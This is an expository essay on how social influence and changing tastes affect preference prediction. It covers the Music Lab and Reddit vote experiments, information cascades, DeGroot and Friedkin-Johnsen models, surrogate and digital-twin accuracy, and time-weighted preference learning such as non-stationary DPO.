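Later experiments have mostly supported it. Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 mostly adult participants and got similar results. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, replaced the songs with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. The pictures' success was again unequal and unpredictable, though separate groups also developed distinct tastes.

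*Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,008 participants. Each participant looked at up to 12 small black-and-white images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels, and added the result to the collection. In half of the 128 collections, participants could see how often others had picked each image. In those collections, the images became less varied, picks were spread less evenly among them (a Gini coefficient of 0.69, against 0.61 in the other collections), and participants made smaller changes.

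Gautheron and colleagues estimated that picking the most popular image mainly replaced picking at random, not picking on merit. This suggests that people follow the crowd mostly when they have no strong view. But the researchers told participants to make images that others would pick, which gave them a reason to follow fashion that people don't have when choosing dinner, for example.

### Whether an early accident lasts

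van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that whether an option keeps a lead it gained by luck depends on how strongly people respond to the crowd. Suppose only 15% of diners would choose the fish over the lamb on their own, but 95% of the early diners happened to choose fish. If each new group lands halfway between its own taste and the crowd's, 55% of the next group choose fish. That lowers the total share for fish, so the group after that chooses it less often still, and the share keeps falling towards 15%. Fish stays ahead only if diners who see that most people chose it choose it at least as often as those people did.

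People rarely respond that strongly. In one study that van de Rijt reanalysed, participants tasted three glasses of wine after seeing four invented ratings. Two glasses held the same wine, and 66% of participants preferred the one with the better ratings (counting ties as half). The third held the same wine with vinegar added. All four invented ratings placed it above the lowest-rated glass, but only 17% of participants did.

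Van de Rijt also split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads were closer to the independent group's ranking. He then ran an experiment in which 5,068 people chose between pairs of options, such as wallpapers, pieces of music and election candidates. False counts gave the less popular option in each pair about 93% of the previous choices. In all seven pairs, the more popular option eventually overtook it.

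In another version, participants saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. The less popular option stayed ahead in two of the seven pairs because many people could not choose the alternative. This version most resembles a shopping or video site, where a system decides what each person sees.

Even when the popularity ranking matches quality, a slightly better song can still end up with a hundred times the audience. Van de Rijt accepts this, and his findings are compatible with the inequality in the original study.

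### Random votes on working websites

The Music Lab was an artificial market, but Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) ran their experiment on a working news site, where users vote comments up or down. Aral told MIT News that it is hard to know whether a comment has a high score because it is good or because early votes attracted more. The team therefore added votes at random. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received an up-vote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 received a down-vote, and 95,290 had no added vote. UPI (2013) reported that users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and cast 308,515 votes.

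The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to vote it up if the researchers had planted an up-vote on it. After five months, comments with planted up-votes had final scores about 25% higher on average. Planted down-votes had no similar lasting effect, because other users voted the comments back up. The researchers attributed the results partly to changed opinions and partly to turnout. An early vote may draw in more voters, and since most votes on the site are positive, extra voters would raise the score even if nobody changed their mind.

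Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and about 96,000 comments. One random up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, but did not clearly raise a comment's. A down-vote lowered post scores by 5% and comment scores by 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues had seen. Reddit shows high-scoring items first, so a single vote can change how many people see a post as well as what they think of it. The scores are also extremely skewed, so a few very popular items strongly affect the averages.

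Effects like these don't always have large consequences. Van de Rijt describes an earlier experiment in which he and colleagues donated to randomly chosen, unfunded Kickstarter projects. Projects given four donations received about eight times as many further donations as projects given none, but less than twice as many as projects given one, and the difference between four and one could have been due to chance. Giving four donations also didn't increase the number of projects that reached their funding goal.

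### Three buyers and an information cascade

Copying others can be sensible for each person and still leave the group badly informed. Economists call one such case an information cascade.

Suppose people are choosing between two rice cookers, A and B. One is better, and at first each is equally likely to be the better one. Each buyer privately reads one review, which picks the better cooker 70% of the time. Buyers can see what earlier buyers bought, but not what they read. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own review.

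The first buyer reads a review favouring A and buys A. The second buyer can infer from this purchase that the first review favoured A. If her own review favoured B, the evidence would be balanced and she would buy B. So when she buys A, everyone knows that her review favoured A too.

The third buyer's review favours B. It cancels one of the two reviews for A, so A is still 70% likely to be better. He buys A, as he would have done whichever product his review favoured. The fourth buyer therefore learns nothing from his purchase and is in the same position as he was, so she buys A too, as does everyone after her.

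After a hundred sales of A, the public evidence still consists of two reviews. The odds that A is better are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. A hundred reviews that all favoured A would leave practically no doubt. A crowd like this has about a 16% chance of eventually settling on the worse cooker. If the hundred buyers had instead chosen without seeing each other's purchases, the majority would almost certainly have picked the better one.

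A cascade is also fragile. Even after a hundred sales of A, if a consumer magazine that is right 90% of the time recommends B, the odds for A fall to 5.4/9, or 0.6 to 1.

Real people copy each other less than these buyers do. Van de Rijt reviews a laboratory experiment by Goeree and colleagues, who paid people to guess which of two urns balls were being drawn from. Each person saw one ball of their own and everyone's earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants made the same mistake. When about 64% were wrong, 57% did. Participants gave their own ball more weight than they should have according to the theory, which made their guesses somewhat less accurate but meant that later guesses still added new information. A hundred real sales therefore usually reflect the judgements of more than two people but fewer than a hundred, and the sales figure alone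 doesn't show how many.

### Models of gradual influence

A cascade involves a single choice, but friends influence each other repeatedly and often gradually. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own current opinion and those of the people they listen to.

Suppose Alice rates ramen 2 out of 10 and Ben rates it 8. Alice gives equal weight to both opinions, while Ben gives three quarters of the weight to his own and one quarter to hers. After one round, Alice is at ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5, and Ben is at ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 8 = 6.5. If they keep updating this way, both ratings approach 6, which is closer to Ben's starting point because he gives Alice's opinion less weight than she gives his.

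In practice people often go on disagreeing. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen (1990) accounted for this by having each person hold on to part of their starting opinion:

new opinion = s × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − s) × (starting opinion)

The number s is the person's susceptibility to influence. If s is 1 for everyone, this is DeGroot's model. The table shows what happens if s is 0.5 for both Alice and Ben.

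| Round | Alice (DeGroot) | Ben (DeGroot) | Alice (Friedkin-Johnsen) | Ben (Friedkin-Johnsen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 6.13 | 3.69 | 7.16 |
| Eventually | 6 | 6 | 3.71 | 7.14 |

In DeGroot's model, an assistant that meets Alice and Ben after their preferences have converged on 6 cannot tell whether they started at 2 and 8 or always agreed. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, it can recover their starting preferences from their final ones, but only if it knows how much each listens to the other and how susceptible each is to social influence.

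Both models rely on averaging, so nobody can end up outside the range of the starting opinions. They cannot represent a group of friends who talk each other into something more extreme than any of them first wanted. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a further family of models in which people listen only to those whose opinions are already close to theirs. In these models the population splits into separate groups. Homophily and contagion then work together, which is another reason why it's hard to separate them in data. (Tomašev and colleagues themselves add an AI assistant for each person, which pulls them towards its record of their past values.)

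### Reading popularity as preference

Many systems use popularity to estimate what people want, and contagion makes this less reliable. Suppose diners choosing alone would split 60 to 40 between two restaurants, a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 0.4. If the diners can see each other's choices and the split becomes 90 to 10, the gap rises to about 2.2. The model treats each order as independent evidence, so the system becomes very confident in a strong preference that few diners may have. If it then shows the leading restaurant to more people, the data will seem to confirm the estimate.

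Popularity carries some information about quality, but it is a poor guide to how much better one option is than another, and to the order of options that are close. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) describes the Music Lab as showing that prominent songs got more plays largely regardless of quality. But downloads continued to follow the songs' independent appeal, and mostly did so more closely as the experiments went on.

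Designers can keep an independent group, as the Music Lab did. If a delivery app hides the order counts and shuffles the restaurants for a random 5% of visits, those visits show what people choose without the app showing them what is popular. The app should also record which restaurants it showed each person, since people can't have turned down a restaurant they never saw. Neither step removes the influence of friends or advertising outside the app.

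Some of the choices behind a count may also come from software. Hashemi and colleagues ran a version of the Music Lab on 13 language models, which read song lyrics and recommended songs. When the models could see earlier recommendations in a randomly ordered list, their choices moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's had in the original experiment, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Unlike the human worlds, the models' worlds did not reliably correct themselves. More capable models herded less, and some of the difference between models and people may come from the task, since the people heard music and the models only read words. Still, if many AI assistants copy each other's orders, a restaurant's sales could be very weak evidence of what people like to eat.

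### Whether a borrowed taste is one's own

Alice's taste for ramen can be her own even if she took it up because of Ben. She got her taste for toast from her parents, and she would have few preferences of her own if those she got from other people didn't count. The Friedkin-Johnsen model gives special weight to a person's starting opinion, but that is only the opinion she held when somebody began measuring, and earlier influences had already shaped it.

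A taste picked up from other people can be a person's own even if she acquired it by chance. A Music Lab visitor placed in a different world might have left with a different song. Similarly, Alice might love the first Georgian restaurant she ever tried, though she only went in because it was raining. The rain explains how she came to like the food, but it doesn't make her liking any less her own.

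How a preference spreads matters more than the fact that it came from other people. If Alice buys a rice cooker because a hundred others did, she wants a good rice cooker, and her choice of model rests on a belief about what their purchases show. Learning that ninety-eight of them were copying gives her a reason to reconsider, so an assistant that tells her this is helping her get what she wants. If she orders noodles at work to avoid standing out, she may want both to fit in and to eat curry. An assistant can serve both preferences by ordering noodles at the office and curry on Sunday, without deciding which one is truly hers.

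Deception is the hardest case. If a restaurant bought its reviews, Alice has a complaint against it whether or not she enjoyed the meal, and an assistant should not count her first visit as evidence of her taste. But if she knows about the reviews by her fifth visit and goes back because she likes the soup, the assistant has no good reason to overrule her.

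## How well people and machines predict what someone will want

Suppose Alice's assistant has to book a restaurant for her birthday next spring. It can ask Alice what she will want to eat, ask her partner Sam, or use a model trained on her past orders and those of similar people.

Researchers have tested all three kinds of predictor, but mostly on different tasks. In studies of self-prediction, people often predict their preferences ten years ahead. Relatives usually guess what someone would say today about an imagined illness, and language models usually guess how someone answered a survey. Predicting which restaurant will be fashionable next spring is another task, since it involves a crowd's preferences rather than Alice's. An accuracy of 70% could be impressive on one task and poor on another.

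Each figure therefore needs a baseline, the score a simple rule would achieve. If 95% of people want dessert, someone who predicts "dessert" for everybody is right 95% of the time without knowing anything about any individual.

### Predicting one's own tastes

Alice knows a lot about herself, but how she feels now affects her forecasts. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described this projection bias in 2003. In the simplest version of their model, a forecast lies between what the person will want and what they want now:

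forecast value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

If α is 0, the forecast is correct, and if α is 1, the person assumes that nothing will change. Suppose Alice is hungry now, so a large meal is worth 10 to her. On Friday she will have had a late lunch, and the large meal will be worth only 4. With an α of 0.5, she forecasts 7, so she orders the large meal for Friday instead of a light meal that is worth 6 to her whether or not she is hungry. On Friday, she wishes she had ordered the light meal.

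Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found this pattern in 1998, when they asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Workers who were hungry at the time chose unhealthy snacks more often than those who had recently had lunch. An assistant could reduce the error by asking Alice about Friday's dinner when she is about as hungry as she will be then.

Over longer periods, people may underestimate how much they will change. The psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson named this the end-of-history illusion in 2013. According to *We change more than we expect* by 80,000 Hours, they asked over 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their current personality, values and preferences. Half also answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to in ten years. On average, people remembered changing more over the past ten years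 than people ten years younger expected to change over the next ten. In one part of the study, people would pay $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objected that the study relied on people's memories of how much they had changed instead of measuring the change. If people exaggerate how much they changed in the past, their forecasts of future change could still be right.

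A better test compares people's forecasts with what they later report. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, did this for life satisfaction using three waves of a long-running American survey. They concluded that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) examined the same data and concluded that people systematically expect too little. Results like these can depend on how analysts score a forecast. If Alice expects her satisfaction to rise by one point and it falls by one point, she was right about the amount of change but wrong about its direction.

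More recent evidence suggests that people underestimate change, but it comes from a different task. According to Silicon Canals, researchers asked 887 American adults how much people's personalities change between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with surveys that had followed 166,971 people over time. In the median analysis of the study, published in *Communications Psychology* in 2026, people underestimated the net change 90% of the time. But they were estimating how people in general change, and someone could be wrong about that and still be right about themselves.

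Personality and life satisfaction also aren't preferences in the sense of ranking one option over another. The band experiment comes closer to measuring preferences, but it didn't follow anyone for ten years to see which concerts they wanted to attend. The evidence for projection bias over days is therefore more useful to Alice's assistant than the evidence for an illusion over decades.

### What relatives know

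The best evidence on how well people know each other's wishes comes from medicine. When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors often turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imaginary situations, for example if they were in a coma and unlikely to wake up. Surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers and were right about 68% of the time.

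The two most common suggestions for making surrogates' predictions more accurate didn't work. Surrogates picked by patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

Later work gives similar numbers. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of studies of surrogates, reports a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. Its evidence on whether talking beforehand helps is more mixed. A 1994 study in the review found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average.

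Some errors may come from surrogates' own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Their attitudes to risk also differed from their partners'. Sam might know that Alice hates hospitals and still choose an operation for her because he is more willing than she is to take risks for a chance of recovery.

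Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a baseline rule, derived from opinion surveys, that ignored differences between patients. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could apply the rule, it was right 78.5% of the time. Relatives acting as surrogates did no better, at 78.4%, despite having known the patient for years. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why surrogates scored above 68%.

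High agreement can even hide an almost complete lack of individual knowledge. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted "yes" 97.5% of the time. Two sets of answers with those proportions would agree about 95.1% of the time even if nobody knew anything about their own partner. The correction for chance used in the kidney studies gives

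(96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1) ≈ 0.18

where 0 means no better than chance. This was the best result of the four scenarios. The worst was −0.02.

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over whose partners had answered the same survey. If recovery were unlikely, 94.6% said they would want to forgo treatments that only prolong life. Only 81.3% correctly identified their partner's wish, so they would have been right more often if they had all assumed that their partner would want to forgo these treatments.

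More than 80% of the participants thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. They were too confident, but those who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes "very well" still got about half a question more right, out of three, than those who said they did not know them well. If Sam says he has no idea what Alice would want, the assistant should give his guess less weight.

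### Patient preference predictors

If a rule that treats all patients alike can predict their wishes as accurately as relatives do, a rule that uses facts about each patient might be more accurate than relatives. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed such a system, called a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics.

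*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version of a patient preference predictor, built from the answers of 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, one on information that a hospital would probably have, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation more accurately than the person's partner did, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6%.

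Among the 667 people in the study by Meier and colleagues, 63.3% wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time. The two samples are not identical, but the comparison suggests that using information about each person improved the model's accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Comparing the model with partners is also difficult, because partners could answer "no idea" and a model always makes a prediction. Meier and colleagues found that 27.3% of participants gave the wrong answer about resuscitation, while others gave no answer. How much the model outperforms partners depends on how one counts the "no idea" answers.

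In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose training a language model on data from or about an individual patient to predict that patient's preferences. They had not finished a detailed prototype at publication, so the model's accuracy is unknown.

Earp and colleagues also explain why nobody can fully check a prediction of a patient's wishes. The patient may have left no record of them. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask whether that was right. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to imaginary scenarios and, where possible, on people who are about to lose the ability to decide. They also welcome a proposal to have the system draft a person's instructions while that person can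 still correct them, which would replace some predictions with actual answers.

A correct record of someone's wishes can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review of the stability of end-of-life wishes and reports that roughly 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. A system that perfectly predicted what Alice says today about a future illness would still sometimes be wrong about what she will want when she has it.

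### Simulating a particular person

Language models make it possible to predict a person's answer to almost any question, not just one about resuscitation. A digital twin is a model set up to answer as a particular person would.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. Each twin was a language model prompted with the full transcript and instructed to imitate that person. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, behaviour and background, and answered them again two weeks later.

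The twins matched 68.85% of the participants' original answers, while the participants themselves matched 81.25% when they repeated the survey. The researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the consistency of the person it represented. This normalised accuracy averaged 85%. Twins that knew only someone's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%.

Dividing a model's accuracy by the rate at which a person repeats their own answers is reasonable, because it would be unfair to expect the model to predict answers given by accident. If Alice repeats her own answers 80% of the time and a model matches 68% of her answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. This does not mean that the model has captured 85% of what there is to know about her.

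The original study by Park and colleagues doesn't show how many of the answers were easy to guess. Their revised version, published in November 2026, uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a stricter set of questions. It also adds a baseline, which is to predict that everyone will give the most common answer to each question. This is right 59.3% of the time. The participants' own consistency on these questions was 79.5%, so the baseline has a normalised accuracy of about 75% without distinguishing between any two people.

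A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that rule and the participants' own consistency a model closes. For the twins that used interviews, this is (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 50%.

| Way of predicting answers | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by own consistency | Distance covered from the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | Below zero |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
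| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model also trained on participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth column shows that a model given only demographics predicts almost nothing beyond what most people say, although the third column makes it look most of the way to a copy of the person. By either measure, the interviews and surveys help a great deal, and the last two models' predictions reflect far more about the individual than relatives' predictions seem to in the medical studies. The models' task was easier, though, because some survey questions ask about facts such as a person's work, and the interview directly stated the answer to about one question in ten.

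Oddly, normalised accuracy also rises when people become less consistent. A model that matches 68% of answers scores 85% if people repeat themselves 80% of the time, but 91% if they do so 75% of the time. The score also doesn't show which answers the model gets wrong. When people repeat 80% of their answers, they change 20 in 100, but the model misses 32. Even if it missed all 20 that they later change, it would also be wrong about 12 that they give both times.

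Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose Alice has a settled preference on every yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer by mistake 10% of the time. The formula in Birnbaum's method then gives 82% agreement between her answers on two occasions. A model that knew her settled preferences would match 90% of her answers on either occasion, so its normalised accuracy would be 90/82, or about 110%. It would predict her answers better than her previous answers do, because her previous answers include mistakes.

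### Whether a twin resembles its original

A model can have a small average error and still fail to tell people apart. Suppose most people in an office rate their tolerance for chilli at about 3 out of 5. An assistant that assumes 3 for everyone will usually be close, but it will order a meal that is too hot for the one person who can't stand chilli. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem when it tested whether language models could infer personality traits from people's writing. Many of the models stayed close to what they would have predicted for people in general. The paper reports only a limited number of cases in which models clearly picked up something individual, with GPT-4 doing best.

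Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*. They used digital twins from an earlier project, Twin-2K-500, in which over 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions. In that project, the twins matched 72% of the answers held back for testing, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in new studies and compared their answers with their twins'. They found that the twins were too similar to one another, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and behaved too rationally.

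The 2026 results by Park and colleagues suggest that the first two problems depend on how much information the model has about the person. They compared each twin with a generic simulation that had no such information. Twins built from demographics matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the actual person only 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, twins matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer information removed about half of the difference between the twins and real people.

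Giving the twins more information didn't help them predict choices about money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, including one where a person decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the twins' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 whatever information they were given. The specially trained model's error was 0.24, but it achieved this by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

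This matters for preference learning because the games are the part of the study closest to a real choice with consequences. With a two-hour interview, a model can predict well what someone says about politics or religion, but apparently very poorly how generous that person is when they have to give something up. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do. An assistant with years of Alice's orders would have such records for food, though perhaps not for much else.

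The studies also didn't test whether these twins could predict a change. The participants answered the survey right after the interview and repeated it only two weeks later. Neither study shows how well a twin of Alice built this year would predict her answers next spring.

### Predicting what will be popular

An assistant that perfectly predicted what every diner would choose alone could still fail to predict which restaurant will be full next spring, because diners also respond to each other. In the Music Lab experiment, the same song could succeed in one group of listeners and fail in another.

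In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) asked how much of this uncertainty comes from missing information and how much from the social process. They measured accuracy with R², which compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everything. An R² of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average.

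Suppose two good restaurants attract 80 and 120 customers, and two bad ones attract 0 and 40. A forecaster who knows which are good, but cannot foresee luck, predicts 100 for each good one and 20 for each bad one. The average squared error is 400. Predicting the overall average of 60 for all four gives 2,000, so R² is 1 − 400/2,000, or 0.8. If luck matters more and the good restaurants attract 0 and 200 customers instead, the same forecasts give an R² of 0.24, even though the forecaster knows just as much about quality.

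Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many times people would share a link on Twitter, using only information available before someone posted it. Their data covered 852 million posts by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Information about the content alone explained almost none of the variation in sharing. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had shared that user's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on the posts with the most complete data. Nothing else they tried improved it much.

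Forecasting how far something will spread is much easier once it has started to spread. *Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades* (2013) reports over 90% accuracy at predicting, from early growth, whether a chain of sharing on Twitter would pass a given size. Martin and colleagues call using early growth this way "peeking". But very few posts spread widely, so predicting "no" every time can also score well if the size threshold is high. Peeking could help a restaurant owner decide how many waiters to hire after a busy first week, but not what kind of restaurant to open.

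Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million accounts to see how accurately a post's spread could be forecast in advance, at best. Each person who shared a post had a fixed chance of passing it on to each neighbour. The researchers ran the same post from the same account a thousand times, so a forecaster who knew the post's exact appeal and starting point could be wrong only because of chance.

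When all posts were equally appealing, the best possible R² was about 0.93 under realistic conditions. When appeal varied by 15% from post to post, it fell to 0.60 in one typical case, probably because, as in the restaurant example, appealing posts can spread much further, so their results vary more. Small errors in the forecaster's estimate of appeal also lowered R² a lot. In another case, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error rose from 20% to 30% of the true value.

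Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit on R² is probably not far above the 0.48 they achieved. Their simulation shows that chance alone can impose a low limit, but how low depends on their simplified model of how people share. They also argue that more data would be unlikely to help, because one fact about the user predicted almost as well as all the others together. This argument is weaker, since a different kind of data might help even if more of the same kind doesn't. R² also gives great weight to the few posts that spread very widely, so a forecaster might rank ordinary posts better than the score suggests.

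What counts as missing data rather than chance also depends on when someone makes the forecast. In the simulation, a random number decides whether a follower passes on a post. In life, that may depend on whether she looked at her phone before or after lunch, which someone could record only after it happened. Similarly, facts about the songs in the Music Lab cannot explain why one succeeded in only some worlds, because every world had the same songs. Knowing exactly who would arrive first and what they liked might have explained part of the difference.

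A forecaster who has to commit in advance can't know such facts, any more than they could know the result of a coin toss. A music service could estimate how much these facts matter by repeating the Music Lab experiment with its own users and songs. If a song's share of plays varied widely between the worlds, no forecast based only on the song and the general audience could be accurate for all of them.

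## Learning methods for preferences that move

Forecasts will miss some changes in what Alice wants, so her assistant also has to notice changes and adjust to them. Suppose she orders noodles on 80 evenings and curry on the next 20. The assistant's conclusion depends on the method its designers chose, and each method rests on an assumption about preferences.

| Method | Conclusion about Alice | Assumption |
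|---|---|---|
| Fit one fixed score per dish | She wants curry one night in five | Her taste doesn't change |
| Give recent choices more weight | She now mostly wants curry | Newer choices are better evidence of her current taste |
| Model a hidden state that evolves | Spicy food has come to matter more to her | A few lasting goals gradually gain or lose importance |
| Look for abrupt breaks | Her taste switched after evening 80 | Her taste stays constant between rare changes |
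| Correct for errors | She always wants noodles and made 20 mistakes | Errors are random, at a known rate |
| Ask her again | Whatever she answers | She knows what she wants, and the question doesn't shape her answer |

### Giving recent choices more weight

Exponential weighting gives the latest choice a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by a fixed fraction, γ, for each choice further back. With γ at 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Alice's 20 curry evenings then carry 88% of the total weight, so the assistant estimates that she would choose curry 88% of the time. With γ at 0.99, the estimate is 29%.

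Forgetting faster makes the estimate less precise, because it rests on fewer choices. Over a long history, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) choices, which is 19 choices if γ is 0.9 and 199 if γ is 0.99. The average age of the data is γ / (1 − γ), which is 9 evenings if γ is 0.9 and 99 if γ is 0.99.

Suppose Alice's chance of choosing curry is near 50% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each evening. The estimate of that chance has two kinds of error, both measured in percentage points.

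| γ | Effective sample | Average age of data | Typical random error | Lag behind her current taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 evenings | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.97 | 66 | 32 evenings | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 99 evenings | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Reducing the noise increases the lag. Here 0.97 gives the smallest overall error of the three, but 0.9 would be better if her taste changed ten times as fast. So the designer has to guess how quickly people's tastes change.

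*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) presents an algorithm that infers reward functions from behaviour. It keeps its step size constant so that its estimate can follow a reward function that occasionally jumps. Many other learning algorithms shrink their steps over time so that their estimates settle.

### Non-stationary direct preference optimisation

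Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply exponential weighting to DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on pairs of answers. They let the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula change over time, and aim to fit the scores at the present time, T. Training looks for the model that minimises

loss = sum over all comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log P(the person's choice))

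Here t is the time the person made the choice, and P is the probability of that choice under the model's current scores, which are derived as in ordinary DPO. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches that of ordinary DPO.

The weights counteract DPO's tendency to give more influence to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. Suppose the model has learned Alice's new taste, so it gives one of her old choices a probability of 20% and one of her new choices 80%. In ordinary DPO, the old choice has four times as much influence on the next adjustment. With the weights and γ at 0.95, the old choice has less influence than the new one if it is at least 28 time steps older.

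Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the regret, which is how much expected reward the trained model loses compared with the best possible model, judged by what people want at time T. The proof covers simple models that score answers by a weighted sum of d features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons and B is the drift budget, a cap on the total distance that the true weights have moved. The proof sets γ to 1 − √(B / (d × T)), so more drift calls for faster forgetting. In the team's own simulation, eight weights move a total distance of about 3.14 over 100 steps, for which this formula gives a γ of about 0.94. The exact value mattered little there, since accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

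For methods that assume fixed preferences, four times as much data typically halves the upper bound on regret. With drift, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, and only if B stays the same. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate as data accumulate, B grows in proportion to n, and 16 times as much data doubles the bound. The actual regret probably levels off, because the noise and the lag both level off when γ is constant. Even so, the theorem guarantees steady improvement only if preferences change less and less. It also requires the designer to know B and to have data from every period.

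The experiments used artificial drift. In one dataset, the preferences shifted gradually from those of American survey respondents to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted over 60% of the held-out preferences, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt hardly helped. In other datasets, the preferences switched abruptly from one reward model's judgements to another's. The new method's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most pairs. Without drift, the two methods did equally well.

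These results show that the weighting works when preferences change in the way it assumes, but not how well it would work for real people, since nobody in the experiments changed their mind. For one dataset, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a designer would not normally know.

### Keeping old ratings useful

Giving old choices less weight also discards what they show about lasting tastes. The blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009) describes work by Yehuda Koren, a member of the team then leading the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Koren found that favouring recent ratings was ineffective, and that predictions improved when he discounted older ratings less. This may be because most people rate few films. A thriller someone loved three years ago could still be the best available clue to which thrillers they will enjoy.

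Koren kept all the ratings and modelled what had changed between them. Notes on the method, *collaborative filtering with temporal dynamics* (2021), give formulas that amount roughly to this:

predicted rating = overall average + the user's usual deviation from it + the user's slow trend + the effect of that day + the film's deviation in that period

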